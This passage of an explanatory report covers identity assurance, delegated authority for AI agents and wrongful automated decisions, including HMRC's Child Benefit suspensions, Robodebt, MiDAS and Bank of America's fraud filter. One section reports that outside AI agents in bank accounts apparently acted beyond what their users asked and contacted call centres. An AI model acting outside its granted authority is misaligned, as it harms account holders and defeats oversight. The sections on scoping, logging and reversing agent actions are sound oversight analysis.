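They separate three tasks. Identity proofing establishes who someone is when they enrol. Authentication establishes that the person logging in is the one who enrolled. Federation lets one organisation rely on another's login, as when a website accepts a government sign-in. Each task has three assurance levels, and a service can use a different level for each. The levels for proofing and authentication are as follows.

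| Level | Evidence at enrolment | What a user enrolled at this level can typically do | Protection at login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic details checked against credible sources, with some link to the applicant | See and change limited personal information, but not commit fraud directly | Minimal, aimed mainly at attacks on passwords |
| 2 | More evidence, examined more rigorously | Change financial details, such as where a payment goes | More than one factor, with an option that resists phishing |
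| 3 | A supervised visit in person and at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint | Open many highly sensitive records or administer systems | Must resist phishing and attacks on the verifying system |

To choose a level, an organisation first describes the service and groups its users by what they can do. A tax service might separate citizens who check their own returns, preparers who file for clients, and administrators who grant access to others. For each group, the organisation then asks what would happen if an intruder gained access as one of its members. NIST requires it to consider at least five kinds of harm: failure of the organisation's work, damage to trust or reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. The organisation rates each as low (a limited effect), moderate (a serious effect) or high (a severe or catastrophic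 effect). It must include harm to people who never use the service, such as those who drink water from a plant that operators control online.

Organisations then have to combine the ratings into one, and NIST lets them use either the highest rating or a weighted average. If a platform rates the harm from a stolen account as high for access to information, moderate for reputation and low for the other three categories, the highest rating is high. If low counts as one, moderate as two and high as three, the equally weighted average is 1.6, between low and moderate. Because averaging lets several low ratings offset a high one, an institution that is about to let software act alone has good reason to use the highest rating.

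A higher combined impact rating calls for a higher starting level of assurance. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the chapter that sets out the method, gives an example where low impact suggests level 1 for identity proofing, but authentication still needs level 2 because users can access personal information. An Instagram account with private messages also gives its user access to personal information. Meta let users choose whether to turn on two-factor authentication, and its count of potentially affected people includes only those who had not turned it on.

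The recovery tool was unusual because it served ordinary users, each with one account, but could send a reset link for any account, a power normally associated with an administrator. NIST requires organisations to assess the integrity of the channels through which people get problems put right, and to guard those channels against identity fraud. If a platform demands strong proof of identity at login but weak proof at recovery, an attacker can use recovery to get around the login check.

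None of these levels would have solved Ramirez's problem. Even a supervised visit with a fingerprint would have shown only that the customer was Sergio L. Ramirez, born in 1976, and someone would still have had to compare him with the men on the list.

### Which system acted, and for whom

NIST uses "person" to mean natural persons only, and its guidelines do not explicitly cover programs that access a service on someone's behalf or machines that authenticate to other machines. AI agents create both cases. The relevant idea in these cases is delegated authority, where a person or organisation lets software use part of their power to act.

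Suppose a bank analyst is allowed to hold payments of up to £10,000 and asks an agent to work through the morning's alerts. The agent should be able to hold payments up to the same limit and do nothing else. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to grant an agent more permission than they have themselves. It also recommends that the permission be narrow, that it expire after a set time or session, and that the agent be unable to pass it on.

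The bank can enforce such limits only if it can tell its agents apart. IMDA wants every agent to have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, in practice with a secret key that no other program holds. If six programs share one login, the bank can see from the log only that the shared login froze an account, and it has to cut off all six programs to stop the faulty one. With separate credentials, it can revoke one program's access and list everything that program did. Each identity should also belong to a named user, a department or a supervising agent, and a central register should hold all identities so that the bank can find and remove those it no longer needs.

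IMDA also recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, whether independently or for a particular user. For example, an agent might freeze 40 accounts in a day, 30 under the bank's standing rule and ten on one analyst's instructions, before the bank learns that a thief had the analyst's password. A log that records capacity lets staff review only the ten. If the log records just the agent's name, they have to reopen all 40, which delays the release of any accounts the thief had frozen.

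The rule of thumb is hard to apply to Meta's recovery tool. An agent limited to the requester's authority could not have given a stranger someone else's account, but it also could not help an owner who has lost her password, because she can't show her authority by logging in. A recovery tool therefore needs more power than the requester has so far shown a right to. Comparing the email addresses should have ensured that the tool used that extra power only for the real owner.

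IMDA concedes that current technology handles delegation poorly. Most systems assume that each login belongs to one person and grant fixed permissions, though an agent's needs may change from task to task. If an agent serves two analysts and only one may see private clients' accounts, it has to keep their permissions separate or it will show those accounts to the other. Agents that create other agents are even harder to handle, because the program that freezes a customer's account may be several steps removed from anyone who authorised it. A bank should not let a chain of agents act automatically on customers unless it can trace the chain back to a person or a standing rule.

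### Customers who send software in their place

Institutions also encounter AI agents that they do not operate. At a conference in June 2026, two industry leaders warned that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). On 22 October, Axios reported that large US banks had found other companies' AI agents inside customers' accounts (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

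In most of these cases the customer had given the agent permission along with a username and password. That breaks the rules of most banks, which require people to log in to their own accounts. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to do things their users had not asked for. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their login details to anyone.

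Mills relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no count of agents, accounts or losses, so the scale is unclear. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. This does not rule out the bank having seen agents that customers had authorised, but it conflicts with any suggestion that agents at Morgan Stanley were out of control. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) quotes Mills as saying that in many cases customers were simply giving their login details to an agent the bank had not vetted.

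These agents are so hard to deal with because customers share their passwords with them. When a bank receives the right username and password, it assumes the customer is logging in. It can't tell which agent is acting, what the customer told it to do, or whether she knows about it. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, and an authorised agent from one that had got in by itself.

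This uncertainty also makes the bank's own fraud detection less reliable, because software operating an account at machine speed may look much like a thief. The takeover detector in the earlier example caught 90 frauds in 10,000 cases and wrongly flagged 198 honest customers, for a precision of 31%. Suppose that 5% of the honest customers start using agents, and that the detector flags half of those who do. Wrongful flags rise to about 436 and precision falls to 17%. The detector still catches the same 90 frauds, but within months an automatic freeze that was once justified may do more harm than good.

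Most banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken read-only access, and they have authorised the same for agents or are moving towards it. An agent with that permission can see balances but can't move money, which rules out the most expensive mistakes, though it can still expose everything it reads. Read-only access works best when the agent has its own credential, which names the customer, limits what the agent may see and can be cancelled without changing her password. Banning agents gives customers who want to use one a reason to keep sharing their passwords, and the bank then can't easily tell whether the customer or her agent is logging in. Several executives told Mills that they would need to find a middle ground, but that for now the risks of being permissive were too high.

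### What stronger checks cost

Every identity check turns away some of the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 requests to recover accounts, 1,000 of them from impostors. A stricter check stops 950 impostors but rejects 4% of the 99,000 real owners, or 3,960 people. It reduces harm overall only if a stolen account is more than about four times as bad as an owner being locked out. If staff can then help three-quarters of the rejected owners in person, 990 remain locked out, and the check is worthwhile even if a stolen account is only slightly worse than a lockout, leaving aside what the staff cost.

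Much of this burden falls on people without the usual documents. NIST tells organisations to estimate, before they choose their checks, what kinds of identity evidence their users are likely to have. It says identity failures can cause harms such as losing access to benefits for which a person is eligible. Someone with no passport or current address may fail at enrolment, and fail again if the institution requires the same documents to lift a freeze. Remote checks also exclude people without good internet access. For them, NIST suggests appointments at a community centre, a post office or the person's home.

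Institutions can easily overlook people who give up on an application, because they never appear in the fraud figures. NIST recommends tracking how many people fail a check, how many abandon it partway and how long it takes, and comparing the results by area, age or sex. It also recommends adjusting the failure rate for attempts that look fraudulent, because otherwise a check that wrongly rejects many pensioners can have the same failure rate as one that stops many thieves.

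Stronger proof usually means collecting more personal information, which can then leak. A birth date would have cleared Ramirez, but birth dates were also among the details available to intruders on Instagram. Once enough criminals know a person's birth date, it becomes weak evidence that a caller is that person, though it still helps to distinguish two people with the same name. NIST does not require identity proofing where a service can carry out its transactions without personal information. Some improvements don't require collecting more information. TransUnion already held the birth year that would have shown its alert to be false, and only had to compare it.

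The remaining drawback is delay, which institutions can reduce by asking for less proof of identity when less is at stake. NIST suggests splitting a service so that people can use its less sensitive functions at a lower level of assurance. The same approach suits automatic actions. If a caller reports a stolen phone and answers two simple questions, a bank might hold outgoing payments for a day, but require much stronger proof before changing the email address on the account. If the caller is lying, the hold delays the real customer's payments by up to a day, while the email change could cost her all her money.

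When a request comes with weak proof of identity, an account recovery service could send a warning to the address already on the account and wait a day before issuing the link. This would delay genuine owners by a day, but it would give owners under attack a chance to object. People who no longer read mail at the old address would not see the warning and would still need help from a member of staff.

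## Checking the facts before acting

An institution can identify a person correctly and still be wrong about what she did. To get a case right, it needs an accurate record, a sound inference from that record, and a rule that applies to the inferred facts. Each can fail on its own. All three failed in 2025, when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used airline data to stop Child Benefit payments to parents it believed had moved abroad.

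### How a travel record can mislead

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. HMRC put overpayments from all causes at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. To find families that had emigrated, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against the passenger details that airlines send the ministry before each flight.

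Those details record an intended journey, so someone who cancels the night before or misses the plane can still appear to have left. Jess Paine lost her benefit over a work trip to Mexico that never took place, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. Another mother was in hospital with sepsis at the time of her supposed flight.

The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother who flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin. The departure date in HMRC's letter was correct. But the Irish land border has no passport checks, so the Home Office had no record of her return, and HMRC wrongly inferred that she had stayed away.

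HMRC could also be right that a parent took the flight and moved abroad, but still be wrong to stop the payments. Crown servants posted overseas can keep their entitlement, as can some people who move to European countries covered by the Brexit withdrawal agreement. A past move may also be irrelevant. If a parent lived in Spain in 2022, moved back and had a baby in 2024, the time abroad came before the claim and doesn't affect eligibility. The rollout affected some families like this.

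These mistakes need different checks. Boarding records would have cleared Paine, and evidence of where the Belfast mother was living would have cleared her. Neither check would help a crown servant, whose case depends on someone reading the rules.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office warned HMRC that travel data could not prove where someone lived and that HMRC should use it only to start an enquiry. HMRC therefore ran other checks before acting in its pilot, from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Staff removed 79 of them for reasons such as a death or an existing enquiry. Experienced compliance officers then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. They found signs of a continuing UK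 job for 527 people, 12% of the 4,262, and took no action against them.

HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 2,245 of them, or 61%, ineligible. It found fraud or error in about 50% of its other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It took the 61% as support for its practice of suspending payments on the day it opened an enquiry. That practice also stopped payments to 1,411 claimants whom HMRC later accepted as eligible.

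### Moving the payroll check

HMRC planned the full rollout at a staff workshop in May 2025. The experienced officers it had expected to use were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. Payroll records take some judgement to read, because an occupational pension, an overseas employer or a director's salary can make someone who has emigrated look like a resident worker. Staff at the workshop decided that the temporary staff could not do this at the start, and moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. Nobody formally assessed the risk. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, later said staff had judged that the move would have no material effect, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

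Two other changes made matters worse. The letter sent to claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area grew from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. The travel data covered five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. HMRC says its staff made each suspension by hand, so these were not strictly automatic actions. But without the payroll check, staff had little evidence except the travel data, so their involvement did little to verify it.

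By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 9,010 of the claimants, or 38%, as ineligible. It had confirmed 8,829 as eligible, cleared another 5,327 through a belated payroll check, and still had 628 cases open. When the National Audit Office announced its findings, it said that over 8,000 eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. That figure excludes the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. In total, HMRC stopped and then restored payments to 14,156 people.

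The missing payroll check accounts for a little over a third of those suspensions. Many of the other 8,829 would also have happened under the pilot's rules, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries in the pilot too. HMRC has apologised mainly for dropping the check, but suspending payments first did more of the harm.

The data was least accurate in Northern Ireland. Marks (2026) reported to the committee that HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the claimants eligible, so only about one match in ten was right. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases seem enough, because if nine in ten of those people were also eligible, a simple table of results by region would have shown it.

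HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The share of ineligible claimants was 61% in the pilot and 38% in the rollout, but these percentages have different denominators. The 61% is a share of enquiries, which began only after the payroll check had removed people, while the 38% is a share of all the matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check later cleared. The National Audit Office therefore recalculated the pilot's figure as a share of matches, which gives 54%. The last row below instead excludes the cleared cases from the rollout's figure.

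| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Left after the payroll check | 3,656 | 18,467 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches investigated | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible, as a share of those left after the check | 61% | 49% |

The rollout did worse on either measure, so moving the payroll check cannot be the whole explanation. HMRC thinks the main reason is that, once complaints mounted, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If so, some emigrants may have wrongly regained the benefit, which would put the true share of ineligible claimants above 38%. The five-year window probably worked in the opposite direction by catching people who had been away years earlier and had long since returned. The late payroll check was also cruder than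 the pilot's and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the 16-point fall.

### Asking before suspending

In the threshold W / (W + M), M is the loss from failing to act. For HMRC, that loss was only the benefit it would have paid while waiting for an answer. An emigrant might draw benefit for years if nobody asked, but HMRC was going to ask whether or not it suspended payments first.

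The average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children and receives about £40 a week, or £170 a month, at 2026–27 rates. In the latest figures for the rollout, 39% of suspended claimants were ineligible. At that rate, suspending first costs less than giving everyone a month to reply only if a wrongful suspension does less than about £109 of harm. At the pilot's rate of 61%, the limit is about £266. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, so the harm comes from the gap in income, the worry and the work of proving residence. Collecting three months of bank statements, travel tickets and letters from a school and a doctor could easily take most of a day. This makes suspending first hard to defend in the rollout, though it was arguable in the pilot.

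The amount of public money at stake was also small. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.6 million, under 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC might have recovered some of it.

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before suspending payments, and a further month before ending the claim. It moved the payroll check back to the start and added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, so that fewer people who fly out and come home by sea or rail appear not to have returned. It also began screening out Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland, children born after the parent's absence, and people it knew to be eligible under international agreements. Claimants now have to produce two kinds of evidence instead of four. Journeys that never took place can still trigger an enquiry. The new form lets people declare that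 they did not travel as planned, but they still have to show that they live in the UK.

HMRC also limited new enquiries to 50 a week at first and 100 from late April, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, with almost half of the claimants in the closed cases found ineligible. Marks takes this as evidence that the scheme still finds many wrong claims. It probably does, but HMRC had closed only 16% of the cases, and early results in the first rollout were a poor guide to the final ones. Marks now expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC proposes to look further back in the travel data again, this time excluding absences that ended before the award began.

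### What a second source adds

A payroll check is very useful for some claimants and nearly useless for others. In an invented example, travel data has flagged 1,000 people, half of them eligible. A search finds a current UK payroll record for 30% of the eligible people and 3% of the ineligible ones.

The search therefore finds records for 165 people, of whom 150 are eligible and 15 are not. Finding a record lowers the probability that a person is ineligible from 50% to 9%, because records are ten times as common among eligible people. The other 835 people have no record, and 485 of them are ineligible. A missing record is weak evidence, raising the probability only to 58%, because most eligible people have no record either.

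An agency should therefore be wary of using such a check to find against people, though it can use it to clear them. The real check doesn't cover the self-employed, such as Paine, or people living on benefits. A blank result is almost no evidence of where they live, so the agency needs other evidence, such as a tax return or a child's school attendance. The National Audit Office reported that HMRC had been testing several other sources, including self-assessment tax returns, border entry records and credit reference data, but had not found one that reliably improved on what it already had.

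A second source also has to be independent of the first, so that the same error doesn't make both wrong. For example, suppose a commercial database lists 80% of ineligible people as living abroad, and 10% of eligible people. If its errors are unrelated to those in the travel data, a listing raises the probability of ineligibility from 50% to 89%. But if the database company gets its information from the same passenger details, it lists everyone the Home Office flagged, and the probability stays at 50%. If it copies half its entries and researches the other half itself, the probability rises only to 62%, though an agency that didn't know about the copying would still calculate 89%.

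An institution therefore has to find out where each record came from, not just count the databases that agree. A cancelled flight can leave a false record in every system that receives airline data, but it doesn't affect the wages an employer reports. HMRC's new ferry and rail data come mostly from the same kind of advance passenger details as its flight data. They can supply a missing return journey, but can't show whether the outward one took place. A second AI model reading the same file may catch a mistake in the first model's reasoning, but it adds no evidence about whether the passenger boarded.

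### Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia

Two older benefit schemes made a bad inference from income records that were often correct. Both took a person's earnings over a long period and spread them evenly over shorter ones. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and honestly claims benefits for the other half. Their $13,000 in earnings averages $500 a fortnight over the full year, so they appear to have hidden $500 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

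Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The system spread quarterly wages over weeks and sent questionnaires to people's online accounts, which many no longer checked. If a person didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the sum in question. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and reversed 20,965 (93%). A wider review found error rates of 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for 22,589 that involved staff. The process lacked a check with employers on which weeks the person had worked. Even a real overpayment would not have proved fraud, because fraud requires an intention to deceive.

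Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across fortnights. Officials had previously obtained details from employers when tax office figures disagreed with what recipients had reported. Under Robodebt, they left recipients to find payslips that were often years old, and charged those who could not a debt based on the averaged income. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the debts had no legal basis because averaging could not establish whether they had been.

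### When silence counts as an answer

HMRC, like the Michigan agency, treated a failure to reply as evidence. It ended the claims of people who did not respond, which raised the share of closed cases it judged ineligible from 8% at the end of December 2025 to 41% at the end of February. In those two months HMRC closed about 9,500 cases and found 8,600 of them ineligible. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that 5,600 people had not responded to calls or letters and so were "deemed to have left the country".

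Many of them surely had left, since a letter to an old British address would never reach them. Others may have been ill, moved house within the UK or found the form too difficult. HMRC's published totals do not separate people it confirmed were abroad from people who never replied. By April, HMRC had reopened 507 cases it had first judged ineligible, after the claimants asked it to reconsider. By July, the ineligible total had fallen from 9,600 to 9,300.

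HMRC's records also had more ordinary faults. In January Marks told the committee that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible by the end of December. HMRC later cut that figure to 12,800 because it had wrongly included cases that it had screened but never opened, according to *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of an HMRC letter. Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that HMRC could not fully separate the people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent in evidence (Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*). An agency that doesn't record why it cleared each person has trouble learning which of its checks work.

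Complaints gave no warning either, because HMRC tracked them for all its Child Benefit enquiries together and the total did not rise. Calls about the travel enquiries were a better signal, rising from 4% of open cases in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC did not recognise the problem until mid-October, and it opened about 17,500 more enquiries in the four weeks from 29 September.

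An invented example shows the problem with relying on the people who object. An agency suspends payments to 1,000 people, 600 of whom are eligible. Of the eligible people, 480 prove it and 120 never reply. The agency records those 120 as ineligible, along with the 400 who really are, and reports that 52% of its suspensions were right, when the true figure is 40%. Later, 30 of the 520 people ruled ineligible appeal, and 25 win. The agency can claim an error rate below 5% because it reversed only 25 of 520 rulings, while its critics can point out that 83% of appeals succeeded. The real error rate is 23% (120 of 520), which neither side can work out from the appeals.

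If the agency then trains its next model on those 520 rulings, including the mistaken ones, the model will learn to score the kinds of people who don't answer letters as likely to be ineligible. Those people will get more letters, and when they don't answer those either, the model will appear to be correct.

A random audit avoids this circularity. The agency picks 100 of the 520 rulings at random and investigates each one fully, whether or not the person complained. On average it will find 23 mistakes, and the result will usually be within about eight percentage points of the true error rate, which is precise enough to rule out both 5% and 83%. The investigators need evidence that does not depend on a reply, such as school attendance, a doctor's registration or a visit to the address. Some cases will stay unresolved, so the agency should report the error rate as a range. If it finds 20 mistakes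 and can't settle ten cases, the error rate in the sample is between 20% and 30%. Checking that staff followed the procedure is not enough, because they can follow it correctly and still have no evidence except an unanswered letter.

Actions that prevent the suspected event are harder to audit. A bank that stops a payment may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. One remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments it would have held, with a low limit on the amount. The bank accepts a few small losses to learn how often its holds are right.

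Auditing only the flagged cases also leaves out whatever the software missed. HMRC's pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, but HMRC opened enquiries only into people matched by the travel data, so it could not tell how many of the other 195,738 had emigrated. Because such cases are rare, even an audit of 1,000 of them would give only a rough estimate. If 0.5% had emigrated, the audit would find about five, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. An agency needs to audit several thousand unflagged people to measure what its software misses, while 100 audits of its adverse rulings would have been enough to show that about a quarter were wrong.

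## Recourse and the limits of undoing

An institution that finds a mistake still has to correct it, and the time this takes can matter more than the quality of its software. In the earlier example, a wrongful freeze caused £60 of harm if it lasted a day and £3,300 if it lasted 30 days.

### Restoring a record and restoring a person

Unfreezing an account restores the bank's record, but the customer may have missed her rent in the meantime, and her landlord may have started to evict her. The bank can't undo the eviction, because the decision now belongs to the landlord.

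Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exactly undoing an AI agent's action: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is undoing the action must already be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A freeze usually meets the first requirement. It fails the second if the customer has to prove her identity to another organisation, and it fails the third once a landlord or lender reacts to a missed payment.

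The customer's rollback window is the time before outsiders react, and its length depends little on the software. If her rent is due on the 1st, an account freeze on the 3rd leaves the bank about four weeks to correct a mistake before she misses a payment, while a freeze on the 30th leaves a day or two.

Restoring an old record can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring the copy saved before an agent's edit also erased changes someone else had made since. Merging the versions preserved both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved. If a bank resets an account to Monday's balance, it wipes out wages that arrived on Wednesday. The bank should instead reverse the mistaken action and leave later entries alone.

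Few agent systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a bad decision, and fewer still could reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that shows in advance which steps the software can and can't reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

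An institution can also label each type of action in advance. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses the labels reversible, compensable and irreversible. At the same level of uncertainty, a reversible action can proceed under monitoring while an irreversible one is referred to a person. When Sufi, a co-author, used AI assistance to review draft labels for 148 software tools, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. One such review is weak evidence of the true error rate, but it suggests that first drafts tend to underestimate how hard actions are to undo.

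### A five-minute limit

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes that any action software takes on its own must be reversible in under five minutes, counted from the detection of a problem to the return to the earlier state. Before acting, the system must save that state or have a tested way to compensate for the change. If an action can't meet the limit, a person must decide whether to take it, however minor it seems.

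The five minutes are a design target, and Goujon reports no measurements. The rule was written for large computer systems, where a typical automatic action is restarting a server or adjusting its capacity. It suits them well because monitoring software can detect a failed restart within seconds, and undoing an action usually requires only restoring the earlier configuration.

Suppose instead that a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account on the 1st of the month. Its letter arrives on the 6th, she gets through by phone on the 9th, and a reviewer opens her file on the 24th. The reviewer sees the mistake at 10:00 and the account works again at 10:03. The bank has met the five-minute limit, although the customer has gone 23 days without her money.

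Measuring an institution's response time from when it detects an error leaves out the delay before detection. The customer is usually the first to notice a wrongful account freeze, and the bank doesn't detect it until someone there listens to her. Meta disabled its recovery tool on the day it discovered the fault, but the breach had begun 44 days earlier.

Goujon's rule would still prevent some bad automation. A bank couldn't let software close accounts and delete their settings unless it had saved those settings and tested how to restore them. Read strictly, the rule would also have kept Meta's tool from sending password reset links on its own, because an intruder's reading of a private message can't be undone. But that depends on someone recognising that a password reset could expose private messages, and a team that looked only at the password would call the reset reversible.

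For actions that affect people, the bank should measure the time from when the action takes effect until the customer can use her money again. It should also report the slowest cases, since an average of two days can include a few people who waited two months.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards for 12 states. California's cards at first had a magnetic stripe but no chip, and thieves stole tens of millions of dollars from the accounts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). Cardholders who reported a theft had a legal right to an investigation. Until September 2020, the bank might compare the place of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home, check cash-machine camera footage or contact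 the cardholder, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance.

Theft reports surged that summer. Some were false reports from criminals who had obtained benefits fraudulently and wanted more money. On 28 September the bank began running every report through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no theft had occurred and froze the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank had acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume.

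One indicator covered withdrawals that required a PIN, so every Californian who reported a theft at a cash machine met it. It therefore couldn't separate victims from criminals, and its precision was the share of those reports that were false.

People with frozen accounts could neither spend their benefits nor receive new ones for weeks, and in some cases months. Some missed phone and utility bills or paid late fees and interest on other accounts, and some faced foreclosure, eviction or car repossession.

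To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the Employment Development Department (EDD), the state agency that awarded the benefits. In July 2020, EDD had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it was answering and resolving 1% of calls. The bank had met with EDD dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before switching it on.

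On 18 March 2021, the bank replaced the freeze with a block. A block also stops every transaction, but the bank lifts it once the cardholder proves her identity directly to the bank. The filter was no more accurate, but a mistaken flag could now do much less harm because the bank had taken over the identity check. Lifting the block did not return stolen money, however, and the bank kept rejecting theft reports on the filter's results alone until 8 June 2021. In all, the bank decided reports from more than 100,000 cardholders this way.

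In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the redress was expected to cost hundreds of millions more. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB's order forbids the bank to reject a theft report or freeze one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter.

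The OCC ended its own order against Bank of America in June 2026 (Hill, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, 2026). Two months later, a judge ruled that the bank must face trial on claims by more than 100,000 Californians (Daily Journal, *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*, 2026).

In December 2023 the CFPB ordered U.S. Bank to pay $5.7 million in redress and a $15 million penalty for freezing tens of thousands of unemployment accounts without giving people an adequate way to prove their identity. According to the law firm Hudson Cook's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*, the bank's call-centre staff kept telling people to fax in their documents even after it had introduced a mobile verification tool. The CFPB ended the order in September 2025.

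### From notice to compensation

Before the regulators acted, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Bank of America to repair its recourse for cardholders (*Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). The bank and the cardholders' lawyers worked out the order's wording together, which suggests the bank considered the terms workable.

**Notice.** Until March 2021, the bank's letters rejecting Californians' theft reports did not mention that it had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020 it sent a separate letter about the freeze, but several days late, and some people never received one. The injunction required the bank to email account holders within one business day of a block, if it had their email address, and to mail a letter within three. EDD also agreed, in March 2025, to settle a lawsuit over how it tells claimants about denials and repayment orders, according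 to Legal Aid at Work's *Major Settlement to Improve EDD's Broken Notification System for Unemployment Benefits* (2025).

Everyone whose cash-machine report the filter rejected got the same form letter, which said the account or claim was believed to be "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity". A cardholder couldn't answer that because it didn't identify a fact she could disprove. If the letter had said, for example, that the bank believed she made the $400 withdrawal in Fresno on 3 November, she could have sent a work rota showing she was in San Diego. The injunction required a written explanation of what each investigation had found.

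**A way to contest.** Californians could report a theft only by telephone. From September to December 2020, callers nationwide waited more than an hour on average to reach the team that could take a report. Earlier that year, the wait had been nearly two hours. The injunction required dedicated telephone lines with an average wait of no more than five minutes, 90% of the time. It also let people prove their identity at a branch.

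Recourse depends on reaching someone able to decide. The bank's call-centre staff sometimes told people, wrongly, that EDD had ordered the freeze. The bank could restore access itself, and it made exceptions for people in hardship whose complaints reached its executives through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Everyone else had to go through EDD. The injunction required a 24-hour line with staff trained to check identities and resolve challenges to blocks.

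The bank had 45 days to decide a reopened claim once the cardholder had proved her identity. If it took more than ten business days, it had to credit her account with the disputed sum while it investigated. This provisional credit shifts much of the cost of delay from the customer to the bank, which gives the bank a reason to hurry. But the customer may still wait two weeks for the credit, which is a long time for someone with no other income.

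Unfreezing an account doesn't deliver the benefits that were rejected while it was frozen, so someone has to find those payments and send them again. The bank also had to restore money it had taken back. In the autumn of 2020, it ran the filter over thefts it had already investigated and reimbursed, and reversed more than 11,000 of those reimbursements.

If a bank has told other companies that a customer is a suspected fraudster, correcting its own file doesn't change their copies. TransUnion had already sent false terrorist alerts on 1,853 people to potential lenders before it was sued. To correct such a mistake, an institution needs a log of who received the data, has to send each recipient a correction, and should ask whether they acted on the original data. Even then, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, a backup can't undo a disclosure. An institution should therefore verify a suspicion before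 sharing it, unless the delay would let the fraud continue elsewhere.

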